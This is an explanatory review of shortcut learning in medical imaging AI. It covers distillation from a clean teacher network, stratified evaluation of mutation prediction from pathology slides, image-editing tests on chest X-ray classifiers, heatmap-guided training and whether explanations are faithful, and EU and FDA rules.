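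The final network still relied on age to some extent, as the 0.73 in the last column shows. Training an encoder to recognise pneumonia does not necessarily remove information about age, and the new head was trained on data in which age perfectly predicted the label. When patient sex was the shortcut, the pneumonia step raised the AUROC for heart failure only from 0.72 to 0.73.

Jabbour and colleagues also ran a controlled version in which the shortcut was the strength of a blurring filter, so they could change its correlation with pneumonia without changing the patients. When the filter was easy to detect, their method raised the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.69, compared with 0.82 for training on unskewed data. When the filter was hard to detect, the method raised the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.82, matching that result. The method still worked when the correlation was weak, but it did little better than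 standard training when the correlation was nearly perfect and the filter was easy or moderately easy to detect.

The approach assumes that the two diseases share useful features, and Jabbour and colleagues acknowledge that not all diagnoses do. For example, an enlarged heart is a sign of heart failure but not of pneumonia. The encoder had probably learned to recognise an enlarged heart in the first step here, because it was one of the 14 public labels.

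### Matching a specialist teacher layer by layer

A frozen encoder can't learn anything new from the biased dataset, even though it contains most of the patients. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025) instead train the encoder on the biased data and use knowledge distillation to guide it. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a "teacher" network. Developers usually distil a large teacher into a smaller student to save computing power, but here the teacher is a network trained only on a small clean dataset.

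The method compares the two networks at many depths using probes, which are small linear classifiers that each predict the disease from one layer's output.

1. The teacher trains on the clean images. It then stays fixed while a probe trains on each of its layers.
2. The student trains on the biased images, which don't include any of the teacher's. Its loss is the usual diagnostic error plus a penalty at each layer for differing from the teacher's prediction on the same image.
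3. After each pass through the data, the student's own probes train again, so that they keep up with its changing layers.

If a student's probe gives a probability p of disease and the teacher's gives q, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

It is zero when the two agree. The feature sieve also attaches a classifier to an early layer, but its target is always 0.5. The following invented numbers show the difference for a student whose early probe gives 0.99 on two films.

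| Film | Teacher's probability | Penalty for differing from the teacher | Penalty with a target of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle pneumothorax with a marker | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| Large, obvious pneumothorax | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.64 |

A fixed target penalises the student as much for detecting obvious disease as for using the marker. Using a teacher instead almost removes the penalty for detecting obvious disease, because the teacher detects it too.

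Boland and colleagues tested both targets on chest X-rays with three artificial shortcuts: faint noise over the whole image, a small square in the same place on every image, and one that moved from image to image. AUROCs were 0.69 to 0.76 with the specialist teacher and 0.64 to 0.68 with a fixed target of 0.5. A teacher trained only on everyday photographs did no better than the fixed target, so the student benefited from the specialist teacher's knowledge of the disease.

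Bassi, Ali and colleagues (2024) train a student to reproduce a larger teacher's heatmaps instead of its predictions. *Teaching Invariance Using Privileged Mediation Information* uses variables that lie on the causal path between the image and the label.

### How deep in the network a shortcut appears

Boland and colleagues intervened at many layers because different shortcuts appear at different depths. They trained one network on ordinary chest X-rays and others on the same X-rays with a shortcut added to every diseased film. They measured each probe's confidence by how far its predictions were from 0.5. When the shortcut was noise, the biased network was already far more confident than the ordinary one in its earliest layers. When it was the squares, most of the excess confidence appeared only in later layers. An early layer can detect the simple local patterns in noise, but recognising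 a square takes several layers of processing. *There Are No Shortcuts to Anywhere Worth Going* (2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found that a shortcut's visual complexity correlates with the depth at which it appears.

A correction at a single depth can therefore miss a shortcut, and a developer who doesn't know what the shortcut is can't know which depth to choose. The method largely failed when Boland and colleagues matched only the final outputs. They measured reliance on the shortcut by the sensitivity gap, the difference in the share of diseased patients found between those with the shortcut and those without it. On chest X-rays with noise, the gap was 0.83 when they matched only the final outputs and 0.27 when they also matched all 17 intermediate layers. For the moving square, the gap fell from 0.42 to 0.03.

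The invented example suggests why. If only the final output had to match the teacher's 0.60, the student's total loss would be lowest at a probability of about 0.83, so using the marker would still reduce the loss. Penalties in the earlier layers discourage the encoder from representing the marker at all.

Matching five layers worked about as well as matching all 17, but the training program picked the five at random on every pass, so over time it covered the whole network. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether developers should concentrate on early layers for noise and late ones for squares. Boland and colleagues leave that to future work.

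Other evidence favours broad coverage. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) found in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* that shortcut learning in everyday photographs was spread throughout the network, with the shallow layers mostly encoding the spurious features. Their related workshop paper, *Measuring the Layer-Wise Impact of Image Shortcuts on Deep Model Features* (2025), identifies forgetting of shortcut-free features as a main reason accuracy drops. Removing a shortcut from one layer would not restore those features.

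### Results on X-rays, skin lesions and brain scans

For the main experiments, Boland and colleagues used 2,914 CheXpert films, half of them with a pneumothorax, and 1,120 photographs from ISIC 2017. The teacher trained on 20% of each set, or about 580 films and 224 photographs. The shortcut coincided perfectly with the disease label in the student's share. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on images without the shortcut, followed by the sensitivity gap. Of the four augmentation methods tested, CutMix, which replaces random patches of an image with pieces of other training images, was generally the strongest.

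| Images and shortcut | Standard training | CutMix | Distilled student | Trained without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, noise | 0.49 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.99 | 0.74 / 0.38 | 0.75 / 0.13 |
| X-rays, fixed square | 0.60 / 1.00 | 0.74 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 0.08 | 0.75 / 0.02 |
| X-rays, moving square | 0.70 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.04 | 0.75 / 0.02 |
| Skin, noise | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.50 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.07 | 0.81 / 0.41 |
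| Skin, fixed square | 0.67 / 0.78 | 0.79 / 0.36 | 0.78 / 0.03 | 0.81 / 0.06 |
| Skin, moving square | 0.75 / 0.84 | 0.80 / 0.12 | 0.81 / 0.07 | 0.81 / 0.05 |

The student performed almost as well as the network that never saw a shortcut. It fell furthest behind, by 0.03 to 0.04, on skin lesions with noise or a fixed square. Its clearest advantage was on noise, where CutMix hardly helped. On the squares, CutMix recognised the disease about as well as the student and needed no clean data, but it relied more on the shortcut.

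The remaining gap of 0.38 for X-rays with noise is probably less serious than it looks. On X-rays without noise, the student detected only 57% of the pneumothoraces, compared with 81% for the network trained without the shortcut, yet their AUROCs were almost the same. The student's scores were probably too low on all X-rays without noise, in which case a lower alarm threshold for those X-rays would recover most of the missed cases.

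We can learn little about cancer from the skin lesion results because Boland and colleagues put melanoma and seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth, together in a "malignant" class. A network could score well without being able to tell the two apart.

Group DRO and Just Train Twice need some misaligned cases, so Boland and colleagues tested them with weaker correlations. On X-rays with a moving square, Group DRO reached an AUROC of 0.61 and Just Train Twice 0.60 when the correlation was 95%, compared with 0.76 for the student. At 75%, Group DRO scored 0.77, Just Train Twice 0.75 and the student 0.76. Boland and colleagues used recommended settings for the competing methods and did not tune them for these data, which may have particularly disadvantaged Just Train Twice because its results depend heavily on tuning.

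None of the other methods in the comparison was trained on the clean images, and the main results don't include the teacher's own scores. Readers therefore can't tell how much the student gained from the biased 80% of the data, or whether just retraining a head on the clean 20% would have done as well.

The student's performance carried over to other collections. On X-rays from MIMIC, it scored 0.73 to 0.76, compared with 0.74 for the network trained without the shortcut and 0.46 to 0.69 for standard training.

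Boland and colleagues also used SimBA, a set of artificial brain scans. It was made with a framework that Stanley, Wilms and Forkert (2023) developed to study bias with the researcher controlling both the disease and the bias. The shortcut was a subtle change in the shape of part of the brain, which accompanied the disease label in 65% of cases. The validation data had the same bias as the training data, as they often would in a hospital. The student's sensitivity gap was significantly smaller than that of a network trained in the standard way, but still significantly larger than that of a network trained on unbiased scans. The comparison covers only the gap, so it doesn't show whether the student recognised the disease as well as the network trained on unbiased scans.

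### How much clean data the teacher needs

On ISIC, Boland and colleagues trained teachers on 5%, 10% and 20% of the data, or 56, 112 and 224 photographs. The students improved as the clean set grew, but training the teacher on just 56 photographs still substantially reduced their reliance on the shortcut. Large networks tend to overfit so few images, but a small teacher can guide a larger student. With a ResNet-18 teacher, a DenseNet-121 student reached AUROCs between 0.63 and 0.70 on biased X-rays, compared with 0.50 to 0.53 for standard training.

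The clean images can come from another hospital, but the teacher then needs more of them. A CheXpert student gained less from a teacher trained on about 400 MIMIC films than from one trained on a tenth of the CheXpert films. Boland and colleagues report that tenth as about 140 films, although a tenth of the 2,914 CheXpert films would be 291.

The clean set must also be almost free of the shortcut when the shortcut is easy to learn. Boland and colleagues added the shortcut to a small share of the teacher's diseased films but none of its healthy ones. The student's performance held up when 15% of the diseased films had moving squares, but it fell noticeably when only 5%, about 15 films, had noise or a fixed square. They advise developers to start by removing the most obvious cues, such as treatment devices and hospital logos.

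Their own X-ray experiments may not meet this standard. They treat the original CheXpert films as clean, but many patients in that collection have a real chest drain. A teacher network trained on these films could learn to rely on drains and transfer that reliance to the student, which would raise both networks' scores on other CheXpert or MIMIC films.

*Anti-Shortcut Distillation via Temporal Negative Knowledge Transfer* (2026) uses an early version of the teacher as a bad example and the finished teacher as a good one. The method needs no clean dataset, but it again relies on the assumption that what a network learns first is a shortcut.

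### Signs missing from the clean images

Suppose 2% of patients with a disease show an unusual sign of it. A clean set of 56 photographs, half of them from patients with the disease, has a 57% chance of containing no example of the sign. With 224 photographs the chance falls to 10%, but the set would still contain only about two examples on average, which is probably too few for the teacher to learn the sign.

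The student may then have trouble learning it too, even if the biased dataset contains many examples. If the teacher gives one of these patients a probability of 0.30 and the student's probe gives 0.99, the penalty is 1.14, more than twice the penalty for using the marker in the earlier example. The method can't distinguish a shortcut from a sign that was missing from the teacher's training data. The student also trains on the true diagnosis, which pushes its final probability back up. If only the final output had to match the teacher, the best compromise would be a probability of about 0.66, high enough to flag the patient, but the earlier layers have to match the teacher too.

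Neither Jabbour and colleagues nor Boland and colleagues tested this. A direct test would leave a known presentation of the disease out of the clean set, keep it in the biased set, and measure how many of those patients the student finds. Missing them would barely change the overall AUROC. If the network ranked the 2% of patients at chance instead of at 0.95, the AUROC would fall by 0.009, about as much as it varied between training runs on the X-rays.

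The artificial shortcuts also made the clean sets more representative than real ones would be. Boland and colleagues could leave the shortcut off any image, so the teacher and student were trained on similar patients. A developer who collected pneumothorax films without drains would get a different mix of patients, perhaps with fewer of the large collapses that doctors treat immediately. The teacher would then learn least about the patients this selection excluded.

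Research on distillation in general gives some reason for concern. *Teacher's pet* (Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2021) found that distillation can reduce accuracy on classes with few examples, because the student inherits and amplifies the teacher's errors. In *HuluOPD* (2026), two medical image-and-text models learned from specialist teachers without labels. Afterwards, 64% and 58% of the students' remaining errors were on questions that the teacher also got wrong, up from 38% and 35%. The students still gained roughly ten times as much as they lost, but such an average can hide a serious loss for patients with a rare sign.

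Lukasik and colleagues reduced the harm while keeping the gain in overall accuracy by weakening the teacher's influence on groups for which it was less reliable. A hospital could do the same for a rare presentation only if someone had already recognised it as a group and labelled enough patients to measure the teacher's errors on it.

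## When the correlated feature is itself a sign of disease

Training images without the correlated feature are hard to collect when that feature is part of the same disease. A developer can photograph moles without plasters, but some biological features almost always occur together. In *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) tested a network on 645 colorectal cancers. Of the 106 with a mutation in the BMPR2 gene, 103 also had microsatellite instability (MSI), a condition in which the tumour fails to repair certain copying errors in its DNA.

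Microsatellite instability (MSI) can act as a shortcut for predicting a mutation linked to it, because the strength of the link can vary between groups of patients. But MSI is also clinically relevant, because the link comes from how the cancers develop. Risk factors such as age raise a similar problem, but MSI is a property of the tumour itself.

### BRAF mutations and microsatellite instability

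Laboratories normally find mutations by sequencing a tumour's DNA. Many researchers are training neural networks to predict the result from an ordinary H&E slide, which would be cheaper and faster. *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* (2026) reviews 110 such studies, all of cancers of the digestive tract, liver and bile ducts.

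One common target is BRAF, a gene that helps control cell growth. Colorectal cancers with MSI often have a BRAF mutation, and MSI changes how the tissue looks under a microscope, so a network can predict BRAF fairly well by recognising MSI. This is the main example in the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* (2026), which describes a study of more than 8,000 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer.

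Confusing MSI with the BRAF mutation V600E can lead to the wrong treatment. The Warwick researchers explain in Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* for the study that MSI predicts a good response to immune checkpoint inhibitors, drugs that help the immune system attack the tumour. For V600E, doctors instead use drugs that block BRAF and related growth signals.

### An invented example of a model that uses only the marker

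Suppose a hospital has 400 patients, 100 of whom have a mutation. A model predicts the mutation whenever an associated marker is present on the slide, and ignores everything else on it.

| Patients | Mutated | Not mutated | Model's prediction | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marker present | 80 | 20 | Mutated | 80% | 0.50 |
| Marker absent | 20 | 280 | Not mutated | 93% | 0.50 |
| All | 100 | 300 | | 90% | 0.87 |

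The model looks good overall, but it gives the same score to every patient with the same marker status. Within each of these strata, it therefore can't distinguish patients with the mutation from those without it. Its accuracy is still 80% and 93% within the strata because it predicts the more common answer in each. The tester has to use a measure such as AUROC, which a model can't raise by always predicting the more common answer.

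Now suppose a second hospital has the same number of patients with the marker, but only 40 of them have the mutation, as do 60 of the 300 patients without the marker. The same model's accuracy falls to 70%, below the 75% achieved by predicting "not mutated" for everyone.

### The Warwick study's results within strata

The Warwick researchers identified biomarkers that occurred together more or less often than chance would explain. They then measured each model's AUROC separately in groups of patients who had the same status for a related biomarker, a similar number of mutations in the tumour, or the same tumour grade, which describes how abnormal the cancer looks under the microscope. AUROC for predicting BRAF status dropped substantially among patients with the same MSI status, and AUROC for predicting MSI status dropped among patients with the same BRAF status.

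The replies to reviewers at Nature Biomedical Engineering include figures for TP53, a gene that normally stops damaged cells from dividing. The figures come from two models trained on endometrial cancers from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public US collection, and also tested on a second collection, CPTAC. Both models used representations from TITAN, a foundation model pretrained on 330,000 slides. One model predicted only TP53. The other predicted several biomarkers jointly, so it could learn how they occur together.

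| Test data | Model | AUROC, all tumours | AUROC, high-grade tumours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer Genome Atlas | TP53 only | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Cancer Genome Atlas | Several biomarkers | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC | TP53 only | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CPTAC | Several biomarkers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Performance fell within the high-grade stratum in every case, even with the joint model. But the joint model held up better on the outside data, so learning about associated biomarkers may have helped.

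Another TP53 model had an AUROC of 0.70 on high-grade tumours from the Atlas but only 0.36 on those from CPTAC. The Warwick researchers attribute this to a change in the association between grade and mutation, since TP53 mutations were more frequent in high-grade tumours in the Atlas and less frequent in CPTAC. That can't be the full explanation, because an AUROC for high-grade tumours compares them only with one another and doesn't depend on how many have the mutation. The CPTAC score is below 0.5, so some other cue's association with mutation may have reversed, or there may have been too few cases for a reliable figure.

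The researchers also trained separate models on breast cancers of each grade, so that the models could not use differences in grade to predict TP53. These models reached an AUROC of about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a model trained on all grades together. Smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. An AUROC of 0.73 is still well above chance, so the slides contain some evidence about TP53 beyond the grade, although that evidence could come from another associated biomarker.

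The mix of patients does not seem to explain these drops. When the researchers repeated the analysis on 717 White patients, the AUROC for the oestrogen receptor, which determines whether hormone treatment is likely to work, still fell from 0.85 overall to 0.66 for grade 1 tumours.

A drop in performance within strata doesn't prove that a model used the wrong feature. If a mutation makes a tumour look more abnormal, the higher grade is an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes that effect along with any confounding. Stratified evaluation measures how well the model predicts the mutation beyond what grade alone predicts, but biologists still have to determine why grade and mutation are associated.

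### Comparison with tumour grade alone

The University of Warwick reports that, for certain biomarkers, the models had accuracy scores of just over 80%, compared with around 75% for tumour grade alone. Pathologists already record the grade, so the models improved on it by only about five percentage points in these tasks. The scores may be AUROCs, the study's main metric.

This comparison doesn't show how much the model would add to the grade. Two predictors with similar scores can contain quite different information, in which case combining them could work much better than using either alone. A developer can find out by predicting the biomarker from the grade, then adding the model's score and measuring the improvement. Similar checks are useful in radiology, where Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) reported a comparable problem in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding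 patient and healthcare variables*.

### How far MSI explains a BRAF prediction

Results from a 2-part study can be used to estimate how much a BRAF model gains from MSI. Gustav and colleagues trained a network on slides from 731 patients to predict many genetic changes at once, then tested it on 645 patients from other cohorts. Its AUROC was 0.93 for MSI and 0.78 for BRAF. The test patients had the following combinations of MSI and BRAF status.

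| | BRAF mutated | BRAF not mutated | Share mutated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 | 54% |
| No MSI | 39 | 429 | 8% |

A rule that predicted a BRAF mutation for every patient with MSI, without using the slides, would find 71% of the mutations and correctly exclude 84% of the patients without one. Its AUROC would be 0.78, the same as the network's.

But the network had to estimate MSI from the slide, so it couldn't match this rule by using MSI alone. If its BRAF score had contained only the information in an MSI score with an AUROC of 0.93, its AUROC for BRAF would have been about 0.74. Its actual AUROC was 0.04 higher, which suggests that it also used other signs of BRAF mutation. This fits with the results of Gustav and colleagues, who found AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.70 for mutations in patients without MSI. They interpret this as minimal discrimination, with some subtle patterns specific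 to each mutation.

Training the network without MSI as a target hardly changed its AUROC for BRAF, which went from 0.77 to 0.76 in one cohort and from 0.83 to 0.82 in another. A network can still learn what MSI looks like without MSI labels, because recognizing MSI helps it predict BRAF.

### Adding a disease to a chest X-ray

Researchers can change one finding in a chest X-ray and see whether a model's predictions for other findings change. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, built an image editor for this purpose. It adds random noise to a real X-ray, then removes the noise with an image generator trained on chest X-rays and guided by a text prompt such as "right pleural effusion". Adding only moderate noise preserves much of the patient's anatomy.

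To validate the editor, Cooke and colleagues made eight edited versions of each of 100 X-rays without any recorded disease. A radiologist and a radiology resident each assessed 400 of the 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. Together they judged 93% realistic. Six of the eight findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images that were supposed to show them. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers dropped them from the later experiments.

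The readers saw no unedited X-rays for comparison, which may have inflated the realism score. The edits also added diseases that nobody had requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92% of the images with added oedema, which makes medical sense, but it also appeared in 35% to 50% of the images for every other finding.

Cooke and colleagues then tested two existing multi-task classifiers and two existing foundation models (ElixrB and Ark+). In all four, adding one finding changed the predictions for all the others. They measured these changes in percentiles, ranking each prediction among the same model's predictions for the whole collection. Ark+ was the least affected overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points.

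Some of these changes may have been correct. If an edit also enlarged the heart, a good model should predict an enlarged heart. Cooke and colleagues therefore compared the predictions with how often the readers had seen each finding in the edited images. Editing may also leave traces that people can't see, which is a more difficult problem. Both foundation models tended to predict oedema whatever finding the editor had added, which could be shortcut learning or a response to such traces. The study compared each edited X-ray with its unedited original, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Running the editor on the same X-rays with a prompt for a normal chest would have been a useful control.

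### Retraining on edited X-rays

To reduce reliance on off-target findings, Cooke and colleagues trained a classifier on 65,315 real NIH X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones. When a synthetic image's prompt did not mention a finding, they set the training label for that finding to the share of similar images in which the readers had seen it. The table compares this classifier with an existing one trained only on real NIH X-rays.

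| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edited X-rays | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edited X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Oedema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The new classifier's AUROC was higher for every finding on NIH X-rays and for all but lung mass on PadChest. It also responded much less to off-target findings, although adding a lung mass still raised its prediction of pneumonia too much.

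The higher AUROCs may have little to do with shortcuts. On the NIH X-rays, the largest gains were for oedema and hernia, which appear in only 0.4% and 0.3% of that collection. The edited images added thousands of examples of each, and this alone could have improved the classifier.

Retraining also introduced the opposite error. The classifier tended to underpredict a finding when another was present, which Cooke and colleagues call negative shortcut learning. They attribute this to adding only one finding to each image, which taught the classifier that one disease makes others less likely. This over-suppression would harm patients with several diseases. They suggest adding several findings to the same image or recalibrating the classifier during training.

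Ark+ relied on associated findings but still performed well at another hospital. On PadChest, it outperformed the new classifier on five of the six findings, including pneumonia (0.88 compared with 0.69). This doesn't show that the reliance helped, because Ark+ had much more training data.

### Whether to remove the association

The Warwick researchers and Cooke et al. treat co-occurring disease as a confounder, and want models to recognise each condition by its own signs. Other researchers build the associations into their models. *C2A* (Gogineni, Shaik et al., 2026) starts with a table of how often chest findings occur together and uses evidence for one finding to adjust the scores of related ones. Performance improved mainly for findings that often accompany others and are hard to see clearly, such as atelectasis.

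*Learning Sparse Label Couplings for Multilabel Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2025) criticises standard classifiers for ignoring "clinically meaningful co-occurrence patterns", but RoentMod's results suggest that these classifiers already use such patterns without being designed to.

The argument for keeping these associations is that clinicians use them too. Suppose a faint haze on an X-ray is equally likely to be oedema or something harmless, and an enlarged heart is three times as common in patients with oedema as in those without it. A radiologist who sees an enlarged heart should raise the probability of oedema from 50% to 75%. A model that has learned to ignore the heart would leave it at 50%.

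Both positions can be right because they concern different claims about what a model's result means. If the result is taken to mean that a tumour has a particular mutation, the model must distinguish mutated from unmutated tumours both among patients with MSI and among those without it. A model that only detects MSI can't do this, however high its overall AUROC. Existing data are sometimes too limited to test such a claim properly. For example, Gustav and colleagues had only three patients with a BMPR2 mutation and no MSI, far too few to measure how well the network recognises the mutation in such patients.

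If a prediction means only that the patient is likely to have a BRAF mutation, MSI is legitimate evidence for it. In Gustav and colleagues' test set, 54% of patients with MSI had the mutation, compared with 21% of all patients. Sequencing only the patients with MSI would miss 39 of the 135 mutations. Probabilities used this way have to be calibrated at the hospital where the model is used.

A reviewer for Nature Biomedical Engineering asked why an oncologist would accept a prediction with 90% accuracy when a standard laboratory test gives a direct answer. The Warwick researchers agreed that current models should not replace such tests. They recommend using the models to decide whom to test first, with a laboratory test to confirm the result, and to study old samples that cannot be tested further. Gustav and colleagues also propose their network for pre-screening.

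Even a well-calibrated probability can mislead a doctor who doesn't know what it is based on. In the invented example, a patient with the marker has an 80% chance of having the mutation, or odds of 4 to 1. A positive prediction is 12 times as common among all patients with the mutation as among those without it. A doctor who already knew about the marker and treated the prediction as new evidence would multiply the odds by 12 and get 98%. But the model has only detected the marker, so the probability is still 80%. To prevent this mistake, a developer can report how much the prediction changes the odds within each stratum, which in this example is not at all.

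## Explanations, and whether they are true of the model

A doctor can discount a prediction that merely repeats a known marker, but only if an explanation shows what the prediction is based on. The explanation may be a heatmap over the image, a written rule or a paragraph describing the findings. It is interpretable if a clinician can follow it, and faithful if it shows what the model used to reach its prediction. Whether the findings it reports are present in the patient's data is a separate question.

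An explanation can meet one of these demands and fail another. If a network recognises pneumothorax by the chest drain, a heatmap that highlights the drain is interpretable and faithful, and the drain is in the image, although the model is a bad one. A heatmap that highlighted the lung would look better to a radiologist but would be unfaithful. A printout of every weight in the network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could follow it. A report-writing program can fluently describe the edge of a collapsed lung on a film that shows none. The demands also conflict, because making an explanation easier to follow usually means leaving out part of what the model did.

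### What regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act mainly addresses interpretability. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and the instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it. Neither article sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful to the model.

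These duties do not apply yet because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published on 24 July 2026, postponed them. AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for products under the laws listed in Annex I. Medical devices belong to the second group and, according to MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter*, remain subject to both the AI Act and the EU's device regulations. But the amended Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, allows limits on several requirements, including Article 13, where product law protects people at least as well.

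The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* in January 2025 as a draft of non-binding recommendations, so it has no date of application. It includes an example of a model card, a short standard summary of a model. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the draft encourages clear labelling that explains what the AI does and its limits. The FDA later put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda. Taylor (2026) reported on 2 October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that AI was among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027.

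A manufacturer could describe a model's accuracy and limits correctly without knowing which features the model uses. Developers most often try to identify those features with heatmaps.

### Training a network to produce the right heatmap

Some developers use the heatmap as a training target as well. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, give the general form of the loss:

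loss = prediction error + λ · explanation error

The explanation error measures how far the model's heatmap departs from the regions a person has marked as relevant or irrelevant, and λ sets the error's weight.

Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification*, applied the idea to films labelled COVID-19, other lung opacity, viral pneumonia or normal. Each film came with a mask of the lungs. Their method alternates between two networks:

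1. The classifier makes a prediction, and the program computes a class activation map for the correct label. At each position in the last layer, it multiplies every feature by the weight that the feature has for that label, adds up the results, sets negative sums to zero and rescales the map to between 0 and 1.
2. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell these heatmaps from real lung masks.
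3. The classifier then changes its weights to lower the combined loss.

For a film x with label y and heatmap H, the combined loss is

−ln p(y | x) − 0.5 · ln D(H)

where D(H) is the probability, according to the discriminator, that H is a real mask. If D(H) is 0.1, the second term adds 1.15 to the loss, and if it is 0.9, the term adds only 0.05. The loss therefore doesn't penalise heat outside the mask directly, but rewards heatmaps that could pass for a lung mask. The discriminator never sees the film, so a heatmap shaped like another patient's lungs might also pass.

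A lung mask is also a crude target. It covers healthy and diseased lung alike, so a heatmap confined to one patch of pneumonia would match the mask less closely than a heatmap covering both lungs. If the task were to detect an enlarged heart, the same training would push the network away from the relevant organ.

The table shows the results for three standard networks.

| Network | Training | F1 | Heat outside the lungs | Predictions that changed when the film was rotated |
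|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v1 | Standard | 0.849 | 36.0% | 14.0% |
| MobileNet-v1 | With the discriminator | 0.869 | 31.0% | 12.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Standard | 0.878 | 34.0% | 12.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | With the discriminator | 0.909 | 28.5% | 10.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | Standard | 0.898 | 32.5% | 11.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | With the discriminator | 0.926 | 27.0% | 9.8% |

Batchuluun and colleagues retrained six published X-ray classifiers this way, and all six improved by similar amounts. For each classifier, though, about a quarter or more of the heat was still outside the lungs.

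Although F1 was higher with the discriminator, DenseNet also labelled more ill patients as normal, 30 out of 1,500 instead of 17. Batchuluun and colleagues list its predictions for 500 films of each class. With the discriminator, the network recognised 467 COVID-19 films instead of 425 and 459 normal films instead of 427, but only 449 films of other lung opacities instead of 463. In some misclassified films, the heatmap had shrunk to a small part of the lung and missed other important regions. That could be over-suppression, although one pair of networks is too little to rule out chance.

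Data augmentation may also have introduced a new shortcut. Batchuluun and colleagues brought every class to 5,000 films by adding flipped, rotated, blurred and brightness-adjusted copies to the small classes. Only COVID-19 (3,616 originals) and viral pneumonia (1,345) needed copies, so every blurred copy belonged to one of those two classes. Blur affects the lungs as much as the background, so a lung mask does not discourage the networks from using it. The team also made the copies before splitting the data into training and test sets, so versions of the same film may have ended up in both.

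### Why a trained heatmap is weaker evidence

Standard training doesn't reward a network for producing a clean heatmap. If training is changed to reward clean heatmaps, the network can produce one either by no longer using the background or by using it in a way the heatmap doesn't show.

The second way is possible with class activation maps because they set negative evidence to zero. In an invented example, the lungs on a chest X-ray give each of the four classes a score of 1, and so a probability of 25%. A metal token in the corner then lowers the scores of the three classes other than COVID-19 to −2. The token alone raises the probability of COVID-19 to 87%. Yet the corner is blank in all four heatmaps, because the token added nothing to the COVID-19 score and its contributions to the other scores were negative.

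Earlier layers of a deep network can also carry a signal from the corner of the image to a position over the lung, because each position in the last layer draws on a large part of the image.

Training on heatmaps can make a clean heatmap much weaker evidence that a network ignores the token. Suppose half of all networks use the token. With standard training, 90% of the networks that ignore it have a clean heatmap, compared with 20% of those that use it. A clean heatmap then raises the probability that a network ignores the token from 50% to 82%. If training on heatmaps changes those shares to 95% and 80%, a clean heatmap raises the probability only to 54%. These figures are made up, but the direction holds whenever training cleans up the heatmaps of networks that still use the token.

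Friedrich and colleagues trained networks with one type of heatmap and inspected them with others. On skin photographs from ISIC 2019, they scored how strongly three types highlighted the coloured patches that appear in some images. Input gradients show how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Grad-CAM is a relative of the class activation map, and LIME alters parts of the image and records how the prediction changes.

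| Training | Score by input gradients | Score by Grad-CAM | Score by LIME | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 33.2 | 35.2 | 63.6 | 88.4% |
| Penalty on input gradients | 16.6 | 27.4 | 58.9 | 88.1% |
| Penalty on Grad-CAM | 11.9 | 0.9 | 34.7 | 88.4% |

By Grad-CAM, the network in the bottom row looks almost cured. By LIME, more than half of the original score remains.

The disagreement may arise because LIME's explanation is unfaithful to the network, so it doesn't prove that the network still relied on the patches. In another of their experiments, the training images contained a decoy square alongside the digits. A penalty on input gradients raised test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%, as high as that of a network trained without the decoy, but LIME still gave the square a score of 32.1. Accuracy is the better evidence in that case, and it suggests that LIME overstated the network's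 reliance on the square.

Friedrich and colleagues also tried arbitrary masks in place of correct ones. One method, CDEP, improved accuracy on the digits by 18.2 points with correct masks and by 17.8 with arbitrary ones, so almost none of its benefit came from the information in the masks. Batchuluun and colleagues do not report a control like this, and their gains in F1 could have a similar cause.

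### Changing the image instead

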